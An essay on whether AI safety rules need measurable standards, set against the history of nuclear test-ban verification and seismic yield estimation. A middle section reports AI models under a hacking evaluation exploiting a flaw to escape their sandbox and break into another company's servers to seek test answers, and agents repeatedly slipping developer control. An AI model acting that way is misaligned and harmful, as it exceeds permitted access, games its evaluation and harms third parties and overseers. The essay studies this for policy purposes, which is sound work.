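# Measurable Safety Standards for AI and the Lessons of Arms-Control Verification

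## The claim that safety must be measurable before it can be enforced

Governments have begun to write safety rules for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. To enforce such a rule, someone outside the company has to check whether it has complied. States that limited their nuclear weapons faced the same problem decades earlier. Each wanted to know whether the other was cheating, and each hesitated to sign a limit it could not check. Several writers on AI policy now argue that nobody can enforce a safety rule until there is a shared, testable definition of safety.

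An early example of the problem arose under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, whose contents they choose themselves, and then to follow it. In February, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, and within days a nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to receive that rating. Under the company's framework, a high rating requires extra safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project saw no sign of those safeguards. OpenAI replied that they applied only to a model that combined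 high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so the company had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

The state's attorney general would have to bring any case, and would need to establish what the rule required and whether the model had enough autonomy to trigger it. OpenAI both wrote the rule and ran the tests. The Midas Project objects that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a fair point, but nobody has defined the threshold, so a high ranking does not prove that a model has crossed it.

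An evaluation is any structured test of a model, from a list of exam questions to an expert's attempt to provoke a failure. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that different models get scores on the same scale. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what a rule is about, as OpenAI's indirect tests stood in for long-range autonomy. A threshold is the measured value at which a rule begins to apply or a breach begins, such as the "high" category in OpenAI's framework. Monitoring means collecting evidence about what a party is doing, and verification means judging from that evidence whether the party has kept a rule. The Midas Project could monitor what OpenAI published but could verify little, because the two sides read the rule differently and no accepted test of autonomy existed.

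### Duan's case for benchmarks

Isabella Duan defended the claim early and in detail in *Race to the Top*, an essay published on December 3, 2022. Duan observed that benchmarks were widespread in machine learning but still rare in AI safety, and urged researchers to build more safety benchmarks. Much of the essay is about research progress, but Duan also calls safety benchmarks "essential, though insufficient" for outside bodies to audit and certify AI developers, and for governments to enforce standards.

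The argument is that an auditor without measurements can still examine a company's procedures, but must then rely on discretion to reach a verdict. Officials may be incompetent or have interests of their own. Standards may slip where auditors compete for clients; Duan cites some evidence of this from food safety certification, but calls it anecdotal. An auditor with a monopoly has little reason to improve its standards. A benchmark score would leave some room for discretion, but outsiders could check the verdict against it.

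Benchmarks would also help regulators. In a young field, they have to guess what is technically possible, and a wrong guess can remain in force for years. Scores on a common test show the best result any developer has achieved, so regulators can ask the others to match it. Duan cites a safety contest for building sites in Finland, run by an employers' association with unannounced visits by inspectors. More than 70% of the country's sites took part voluntarily, and the contest prevented an estimated 4,000 accidents and three deaths a year.

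Honesty in a language model is harder to inspect than scaffolding on a building site. Duan acknowledges that before anyone can build an honesty benchmark, somebody has to decide what it means for a model to "know" or "believe" something. Duan also doesn't expect the market to supply good tests, because a company that cares about prestige and revenue may prefer a sketchy benchmark, or none, to one that would force it to spend more on safety. Governments have better incentives but lack the skill to design good tests.

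A regulator also needs more than a benchmark provides. When a reader of the forum summary of *Race to the Top* asked what a benchmark was, Duan answered that it should let laboratories and researchers compare themselves with each other fairly. A comparison shows which of two models did better, but somebody still has to choose the score below which a model fails, and that choice is at least partly political.

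Duan expected benchmarks to "rot". Any test does so when developers compete on it until nearly every model scores near the top, or when the technology changes and the problem it measures is no longer the one that matters. Safety tests have a worse version of this problem. A naive honesty test, which catches only obvious lies, gives the same high score to honest models and to models that are good at hiding dishonesty. A company could then cite the score to play down concerns. Duan's remedies are to revise the tests continually, reward people who find fault with them, and replace the word "safety" in their names with a narrower term, such as "robustness". But if a test's questions change every year, its scores no longer allow a comparison between this year's model and last year's.

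Duan thinks even a bad benchmark is probably better than none, because critics can fault it more easily than they can fault a bad habit called "best practice". That seems right for research, but it is less persuasive once a certificate depends on the score, because the public will rely on the certificate and few people will read the criticism. In a comment on *Race to the Top* at the web forum LessWrong, a reader who had at first "strongly agreed" wrote two years later that it is very hard to make a benchmark that people can trust to hold good in situations unlike the test. Safety benchmarks are no longer scarce, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found significant shortcomings.

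Developers have made the same claim about testing. In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, called effective testing a "necessary prerequisite" of effective AI policy. It described its own internal safety policy as insufficient because it relies on decisions by a single private company. It also warned that outside testing would achieve nothing of substance if the tests were easy to run but did not measure safety accurately, and would favour the companies with the most money if the tests were accurate but hard to run.

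### The argument in steps

Put as a chain of premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. To enforce a safety rule, an authority has to find that somebody has broken it.
2. To find a breach, the authority needs a test whose result it can observe.
3. For the test to settle anything, the parties need a shared definition of what it tests.
4. When nobody can observe an activity, negotiators leave it out of the agreement.

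Duan's essay is relevant to tests and definitions. The claim that governments do not ban activities they cannot observe comes from the history of treaties. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where monitors could not reliably identify them. The claim is a prediction about how governments behave, so the historical record can refute it. The ban on biological weapons is an obvious possible counterexample, because states signed it without any system of inspection.

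Arms control shows what a good test looks like. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, take an example from the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz stress that trained people can check a physical reading like this independently, against an objective standard. They find nothing equivalent for AI. Some researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal parts, but they have not yet produced conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

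Events in California in the second half of 2026 suggest that these premises are too strong. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, in an environment whose only route to the open internet was a service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, got out, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they had reasoned that the answers to the test might be there. SB 53 did not require the company to report this. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly exempts the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The event was easy to observe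 once Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, but it fell outside the reporting rule because of how legislators had defined a reportable incident, in a bill they softened after pushback from industry.

California sued OpenAI under the state's general statutes against unfair competition and public nuisance, even though they contain no benchmark or threshold for AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta telling reporters "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", a standard that would apply to any manufacturer. OpenAI says the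 state has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

Courts have long decided cases on words as vague as "proper", so a state can try to enforce a safety duty without a numerical standard. But Attorney General Bonta had to wait until a third party had been attacked, and then depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to disclose. OpenAI itself admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta complains that the company refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. The claim that safety must be measurable before it can be enforced is much more plausible for rules that must prevent harm.

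### Banning the precursor

In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (2025), Katalina Hernández criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every domain, when they define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. Such a rule cannot apply until the harm has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it. Ordinary law can work with vague definitions because society can absorb the mistakes. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic but limited.

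Hernández wants bans on concrete precursors, the measurable things a builder needs or does on the way to a catastrophe. The proposed bans are modelled on nuclear examples: tests with any explosive yield, 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The plutonium and uranium figures are quantities the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to plan inspections, and the missile figure comes from an export-control arrangement, so these three are not treaty bans. They are still stated in units that mean the same thing in every country.

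For AI, Hernández suggests capabilities such as autonomous replication (a model copying itself to new machines without help), large-scale resource acquisition, and systematic deception, but only as illustrations. None has a unit of measurement. Hernández warns that if safety researchers do not define these capabilities precisely, officials will regulate whatever is easiest to count, probably the computing power used to train a model, and company lawyers will look for grey areas in the rules. Hernández compares this to tax avoidance, where a multinational can obey the law while defeating most of its purpose.

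A cap on computing power resembles the plutonium figure more closely than any test of deception does, since both count an input that the builder cannot do without. But computing power is a less reliable measure of danger. A bomb needs a certain mass of fissile material, while a model's abilities also depend on data and methods. As methods improve, a fixed cap no longer matches the level of danger it was chosen to represent.

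### Agreement before definition

Some advocates of a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, argue that governments should agree on the goal now and define the terms later, during negotiations. Trade negotiators work this way, starting from a shared wish for more trade and discovering each other's limits as they go. Nuclear arms control grew through successive agreements on testing, proliferation and missiles, while the aim of avoiding nuclear war stayed constant. Many treaties also contain a procedure for updating their technical rules. On this view, negotiations fail when the parties lack a common aim. States had very different hopes for the pandemic treaty proposed in 2021, for example, and they ended up with general promises that leave each government in charge of its own health system.

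The history of arms control contains an awkward case for the claim that safety must be measurable before it can be enforced. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic weapons under international control, and the Soviet Union made a counterproposal. Both governments professed the same goal but disagreed about how the arrangement would work, and they took about two decades to conclude a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

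Both camps consider verification necessary, but those who put agreement first believe that it is possible and that the exact wording can wait. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares a future deal between the United States and China with the American-Soviet treaties on strategic arms. In the speaker's view, neither country will take the other at its word, so a treaty is unlikely to go through unless each can check the other's compliance. The camps disagree about timing and about whether technical work can catch up once talks are under way. The neutron detector for Soviet missiles supports putting agreement first, since experts developed it for a particular treaty. But physicists already knew that warheads emit neutrons, and nobody has found a comparable signal for a deceptive model that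 all sides would accept.

### Capability, behaviour and procedure

An AI rule can concern a model's capability (what it can do when somebody tries to get it to), its behaviour (what it actually does in the situations it meets), or the developer's procedures, such as which tests the company runs and what it publishes. Developers do not fully control capability or behaviour. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes the methods for steering what a model learns in training as imperfect, and new capabilities as often unforeseen.

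Capability tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a practice server has shown that it can, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy, which is a weaker claim than saying the model lacks it.

Behaviour is even harder to measure, because it varies with circumstances and a tester can try only some of them. The July break-in happened during a capability test that OpenAI ran to score its models' hacking skill. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but it had not told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. A regulator could not have predicted from a score for hacking skill, however accurate, that they would do so.

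Procedures are the easiest to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under SB 53 in which it promised to assign every new model a risk tier, from one to three, in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's complaint that the company had then released three models, including GPT-6 Astra, without assigning any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law, and pointed to evaluations under an older framework. However a court would rule, anyone can check the safety reports for the tiers. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The weakness of such checks is that a company could satisfy the duty to publish a tier for loss of control and still be wrong about the model. It can also describe a precaution that does not work. In the Iowa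 Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state officials complained that OpenAI never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" test environment was secure or isolated.

Four questions bring out these differences in any safety rule, whether for warheads, germs or models.

The first question is what the test measures and how closely that matches what the rule is meant to prevent. The second is who does the measuring. OpenAI judged the autonomy of its own model, while the missile treaty gave each side a reading it could check for itself.

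Both the size and the direction of a test's error matter. A test can raise false alarms or miss real breaches, and reducing one usually increases the other. Anthropic proposed starting with a fast automated test that misses as little as possible, then having experts thoroughly examine any potential problems it finds.

What does the rule not cover, either because nobody can observe it or because a negotiator preferred to leave it out?

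## Why the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions

The idea that negotiators leave out whatever nobody can observe comes largely from the test ban of August 1963, which allowed underground nuclear explosions to continue. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had spent five years trying to agree on a complete ban. They failed partly for the reason usually given, that seismologists could not tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. But American experts badly overestimated that difficulty, and neither the American nor the Soviet government was guided by seismology alone.

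The test-ban talks began because of fallout. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and a member of its crew died. On March 31, 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other two powers did. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first determine whether a ban could be monitored. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that ending tests was a political matter but then agreed, and a Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August.

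### Signals from air, water, space and rock

The experts agreed that detecting explosions in the air, underwater and in space was manageable, or would become so. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account of the conference from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), describes the methods. An explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave that listening posts can record, and it scatters radioactive debris that ground stations or aircraft can collect days later. Its gamma rays also produce a radio pulse, but beyond 1,000 kilometres the pulse is hard to tell from lightning. Sound travels so well in the ocean that instruments can pick up even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away. In space, satellites could look for gamma rays and neutrons, but nobody had yet tried this, and the experts recommended no method for very high altitudes.

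A deep underground explosion leaves its debris sealed in the rock. A distant observer can detect only the seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

Detecting an event means picking its signal out of the background noise and locating its source, while identifying it means deciding whether it was a bomb or an earthquake. The only underground explosion that the experts could study was Rainier, an American test of September 1957 with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). A station in Alaska, 3,700 kilometres away, recorded it. But the station's trace from that day also shows many other signals of about the same size, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical side of the negotiations. About ten earthquakes a day worldwide make waves comparable to Rainier's.

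The experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing towards some stations and pulling away from others, so the ground should drop at some of them. One clear downward reading therefore rules out an explosion. Upward readings at every station do not prove there was one, since the stations that would have recorded a drop may have been missing or too noisy. Scoville concluded that, without a site visit, a government could always claim that even a large underground test had been an earthquake.

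### How many posts

The number of monitoring posts depended on how small an explosion they had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, which would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference adopted it. The remaining 10% would have to be inspected on site. The Soviet experts estimated that there would be 20 of these events a year, and the American experts estimated 100.

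Each post would need about 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 of the posts would be on Soviet soil. Scoville called Soviet acceptance of this arrangement a major concession. Some members of the American delegation had arrived suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a weak system so that it could test in secret. Scoville noticed that Soviet scientists had instead pressed for a system sensitive enough to detect a one-kiloton explosion. He predicted that the Soviet Union would openly break a moratorium rather than risk being caught cheating.

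The experts did not settle who would decide when to inspect a suspicious event. The West wanted an inspection after every such event, while the Soviet Union wanted case-by-case decisions with a veto. Diplomats took over the talks on October 31, 1958, and all three powers stopped testing.

### Too many earthquakes

In January 1959 the American delegation returned to Geneva with data from Hardtack II, a series of tests in Nevada the previous October. The data suggested that the posts would reach 90% identification only at about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year looked like a five-kiloton explosion, rather than 20 to 100. Between 100 and 500 of them would be in the Soviet Union and China.

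Richards and Zavales report that the true figure for those two countries was about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur, underestimated how well the network would perform, and used a relation between magnitude and explosive yield that later measurements did not support. The Air Force's count of small Soviet earthquakes came from records of just two years, 1932 and 1936. Soviet scientists challenged the American numbers, and even some Air Force scientists doubted them. But Burr and Montford write that the work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error.

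When Soviet, American and British scientists met again in Geneva in late 1959, they had the same data in front of them and still could not agree. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, reconstructs the quarrel from the verbatim records. It turned on which readings to trust. The Soviet side threw out stations between roughly 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The Americans kept them, which lowered the average magnitude. Each side then fitted a line relating magnitude M to yield Y in kilotons:

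- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones, so a difference of half a unit greatly changes the count. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year exceeded the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000.

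Barth found no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told the Americans to disagree. Yet the scientists divided strictly by nationality, and even Hans Bethe, an American physicist who strongly supported a ban, sided with the other Americans. The two sides had physical measurements in agreed units but still reached different answers, because they had to choose which readings to include and had few to choose from.

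### The big hole

Opponents of a ban also argued that a country could muffle an underground test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity, a method called cavity decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks it, producing strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure drops before it reaches the wall, so the wall flexes and springs back, and the waves are much weaker. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, calculated that decoupling could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton explosion. Decoupling also threatened inspection, because nobody would send inspectors to an event that no station had detected.

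The physics was sound, and Bethe presented it to the Soviet delegation. Its practical importance depended on whether anyone could dig a large enough cavity. An American panel reported in July 1959 that hiding a ten-kiloton test would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres, equivalent to a sphere some 125 metres across, at a cost of two to four million dollars. The excavators would also have to keep the work secret. Another panel, chaired by Lloyd Berkner, thought a tenfold reduction more realistic than Latter's factor of 300. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 confirmed the effect, but the reduction was smaller than Latter's factor. The United States later planned a cavity for a nuclear test of only 0.1 kilotons. By 1965 it had spent more than the budgeted $3.2 million without starting construction.

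Opponents of the ban cited the largest decoupling factor and treated digging the cavity as a minor problem, while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging it. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American negotiators, wrote home that Soviet scientists accepted decoupling in private but denied it in public sessions. One of them argued that a cavity might even strengthen the signal. The chief Soviet scientist, Yevgeny Fedorov, asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent it from ending.

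### A ban on what could be verified

Eisenhower wanted a ban, but in July 1959 his science adviser told him that a violator could reduce the signal from a 100-kiloton test by a factor of 200, to that of a half-kiloton test, by decoupling it. To cover everything down to that size, the United States would have to inspect about 1,715 seismic events in the Soviet Union a year. Eisenhower concluded from these figures that controlling underground tests "appeared impossible".

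On February 11, 1960, the United States proposed to ban only the tests that the control system could verify. The proposed ban covered tests in the atmosphere, under water, in space as far out as detection was feasible, and underground above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts then equated with about 20 kilotons. It allowed for about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and for joint research to lower the threshold over time. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold on condition that nobody tested below it during the research. Eisenhower agreed to a temporary halt to these smaller tests. The length of the halt and the number of inspections remained open, and the leaders planned to settle both at a summit in Paris in May.

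On May 1 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory, and the summit collapsed, although nothing had changed in seismology. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* suggests that the threshold treaty might have failed anyway, since the two sides also disagreed about who would run the control system, but it was the closest they had come to an agreement.

The halt in testing lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed during a crisis over Berlin. It tested openly, as Scoville had predicted. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) says that technical uncertainty, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to win over world opinion had hampered the talks by then. The United States and the Soviet Union together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

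### Three inspections or seven

The remaining argument was about how many inspections to allow each year on Soviet territory. The figures below come from Burr and Montford, the National Academies and Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

| Date | Western demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | about 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
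| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Better science partly explains why the West came to demand fewer inspections. By 1962, a research programme called Project Vela had produced new estimates that put shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 at about 40 a year instead of 100. Only 10 to 15 of them would remain unidentified. Suppose that one of 15 such events was a secret test, and that inspectors chose sites at random and never missed the evidence. Seven visits would give a 47% chance of catching the test, and three visits 20%. Smaller tests would be harder to catch because small earthquakes are more common. Seismologists can calculate these percentages, but not whether a 20% risk of exposure is enough to deter a government.

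The visits would have been slow and intrusive. Inspectors would have searched the area for recent mine shafts, tunnels and signs of heavy transport, and might have had to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. They would have seen much else on the way, so the Soviet Union had good reason to fear inspection even if it never meant to cheat. Eisenhower said in 1959 that he valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March 1963 that Western scientists who wanted inspections were helping to bring in spies. In his memoirs he gave a more revealing reason, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

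Five inspections a year was the obvious compromise. President Kennedy authorised his chief negotiator in the January 1963 talks to accept five, but the Soviet side would not discuss more than three. According to the National Academies, neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose five himself. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his credit with his colleagues by offering three. He also believed, apparently through a misunderstanding, that an American diplomat had already told the Soviets that two to four would be enough.

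Even if the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the number of inspections, they would still have had much to negotiate. The United States wanted elaborate inspection procedures that the Soviet Union showed no sign of accepting. The two sides also disagreed about how many unmanned seismic stations, known as black boxes, to put on Soviet soil. A treaty also needed the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, and Richards and Zavales judge that a complete ban lacked the votes whatever the number of inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, opposed a complete ban partly because they feared cheating and partly because they wanted to keep testing. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could stay ahead "only through an energetic test program in all environments".

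### Moscow, July 1963

On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev offered to ban tests everywhere except underground, and for the first time did not also ask for a halt to underground tests. Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow with instructions to try for a complete ban and settle for a partial one. At the first meeting, on July 15, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections. Harriman wrote in a telegram, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that there was "obviously no use arguing point". The only seismologist in the American delegation asked to meet Soviet colleagues and was told they were all away or unavailable.

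Ten days later the negotiators had a text of five short articles, which provided for no inspections, control posts or international body. Each side would rely on national technical means, its own instruments operating from outside the other's territory. The three governments signed on August 5, and the Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. To win the Joint Chiefs' support, Kennedy had accepted four conditions, the first being an extensive programme of underground testing.

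Only one fully contained underground test had taken place before the experts met in 1958. In the three decades after the treaty, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. *The logic for US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Pifer, 2024) counts 2,056 nuclear tests of all kinds up to the end of 2023, so these make up roughly three-quarters of the total. The treaty did little to slow the development of weapons. It did greatly reduce fallout, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

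Project Vela meanwhile transformed seismology. Before 1960, the field received about $0.7 million a year in US national funding. According to Barth, that funding then rose more than thirtyfold. The money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations, and each underground test gave seismologists another explosion to study.

First motion proved unreliable for telling explosions from earthquakes, because noise often hides whether a trace starts by going up or down. Researchers solved the problem with surface waves, which the negotiators had hardly considered. In 1963 they found that the slow waves earthquakes send along the Earth's surface were usually five to ten times larger than those from explosions of similar apparent size. Comparing surface waves with the waves that travel through the Earth therefore separates bombs from earthquakes. Of events of magnitude 4.5 and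 above, 90% were too deep or too far out at sea to be explosions, and the comparison identified all the rest. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. The network proposed in 1958, which nobody built, would have done about ten times better.

### Who decides what is adequate

By this account, seismology had removed the stated obstacle within a few years, yet governments did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996. One explanation comes from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who finds in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) that governments agree on verification when the key players at home and abroad want the treaty and think that workable checks will not cost too much. Opponents of the treaty can make the checks harder to agree on.

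*Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher, 2019) traces the "adequate" standard to American strategists of the early 1960s, who wanted enough monitoring to deter militarily significant violations or detect them in time to prevent harm. Earlier American policy had demanded proof that inspection worked before any limits began. The newer standard is more practical, but it still requires a decision about which violations are significant, which depends on beliefs about the other side's intentions and the value of the weapons. Gallagher adds that opponents can hide political motives behind technical claims that nobody can disprove. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) says that detection limits and false-alarm rates narrow the range of reasonable positions, and political actors choose how much of the remaining risk to accept.

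The 1963 treaty supports this view, because the tests it banned were not simply those that could be monitored. An American panel had warned in 1962 that tests in outer space would be hard to detect, and the treaty banned them anyway, without requiring inspections. It also permitted underground explosions large enough to identify from abroad. In February 1962 the United States had quickly identified a Soviet underground test of 40 to 50 kilotons. Brown had suggested in 1959 that a treaty could ban underground tests above 100 or 150 kilotons, and the superpowers adopted the 150-kiloton limit in 1974. If negotiators had wanted to leave out only what they could not monitor, they could have set a similar limit in 1963.

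Gallagher's argument has its own weakness, because any failure can be explained afterwards by claiming that somebody did not want to succeed. Eisenhower did want to, yet the technical briefing of July 1959 turned him towards a limited treaty. Some of the doubts were also well founded, and a cautious official in 1961 had grounds for wanting inspections. In December of that year the United States exploded a three-kiloton device 350 metres down in the salt of New Mexico. Seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, which would have marked it as an earthquake, and placed it outside the area that inspectors could have searched under the Soviet rules.

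The limits of seismology therefore explain why the West demanded inspections for underground tests in particular. That demand prevented a full ban more because of Soviet secrecy than because of seismology, which also doesn't explain why the treaty put no limit on underground yields. If the negotiators had known in 1963 what seismologists knew by 1970, the United States could have dropped its demand for most inspections and Khrushchev would have lost his main objection, but the Joint Chiefs would still have wanted to test.

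## How the limit on underground explosions was measured, from 150 kilotons to zero

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground weapon tests of more than 150 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017) says this is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. No other arms-control rule comes as close to a numerical safety standard. The two governments agreed on what to measure, the unit and the limit, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away easily recorded any explosion near that limit. Yet American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it for much of the next sixteen years, partly because they corrected too little for the rock beneath the Soviet test site.

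Seismology had little to do with the choice of 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 after hearing overnight that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits. The highest interfered least with the American weapons programme, and it took effect only in April 1976, which gave the United States and the Soviet Union almost two years to test their next generation of large warheads first.

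Bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. A 1976 companion treaty applied the 150-kiloton limit to individual explosions for digging canals and other industrial work, which stopped either side from passing off a larger weapon test as engineering.

### From magnitude to yield

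A distant seismologist estimates yield in two steps. The first is to average the strength of the waves at many stations into a magnitude, m. The second is to convert the magnitude into a yield, Y, in kilotons, with a relation of the form

m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Seismologists find both by plotting past explosions of known yield. The United States had such data from its own tests in Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara, but almost none from Soviet sites.

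The constants that the American government used were secret. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives later published ones, for magnitudes based on P waves, the fast compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth:

- Nevada: m = 3.87 + 0.86 log₁₀(Y)
- Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.77 log₁₀(Y)

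For a Soviet explosion of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, the Semipalatinsk relation gives a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.77 × log₁₀(150), or 6.13. An analyst who had only the Nevada relation would solve 6.13 = 3.87 + 0.86 log₁₀(Y) and get a yield of about 420 kilotons, 2.8 times the true value. The same analyst would estimate a 50-kiloton Soviet test at 157 kilotons, which is also over the limit.

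The figure of 420 comes from extending the Nevada line beyond the explosions used to fit it, which were all below 150 kilotons. But Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, found an even bigger discrepancy using a Nevada line fitted to large explosions. That line gave yields for 33 Soviet tests that were three to four times those they calculated from surface waves.

### Hot rock under Nevada

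The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, attributes the difference to the age and temperature of the rock. Nevada is geologically young and still deforming. The rock deep beneath the test site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of P waves. Semipalatinsk lies on old, cold, rigid rock that transmits P waves strongly. Surface waves mostly bypass the hot zone, so they gave a useful check on yields estimated from P waves.

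American seismologists had seen the effect in a US test. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

Seismologists can correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, the bias correction, from each Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. With the constants above, the right correction at 150 kilotons is 0.38. Evernden and Marsh used surface waves and the travel times of P waves to estimate a correction of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk, while other seismologists preferred 0.35. The US government adopted 0.2 in 1977. With that correction, the formula still gives an estimate of about 245 kilotons for the 150-kiloton explosion in the example.

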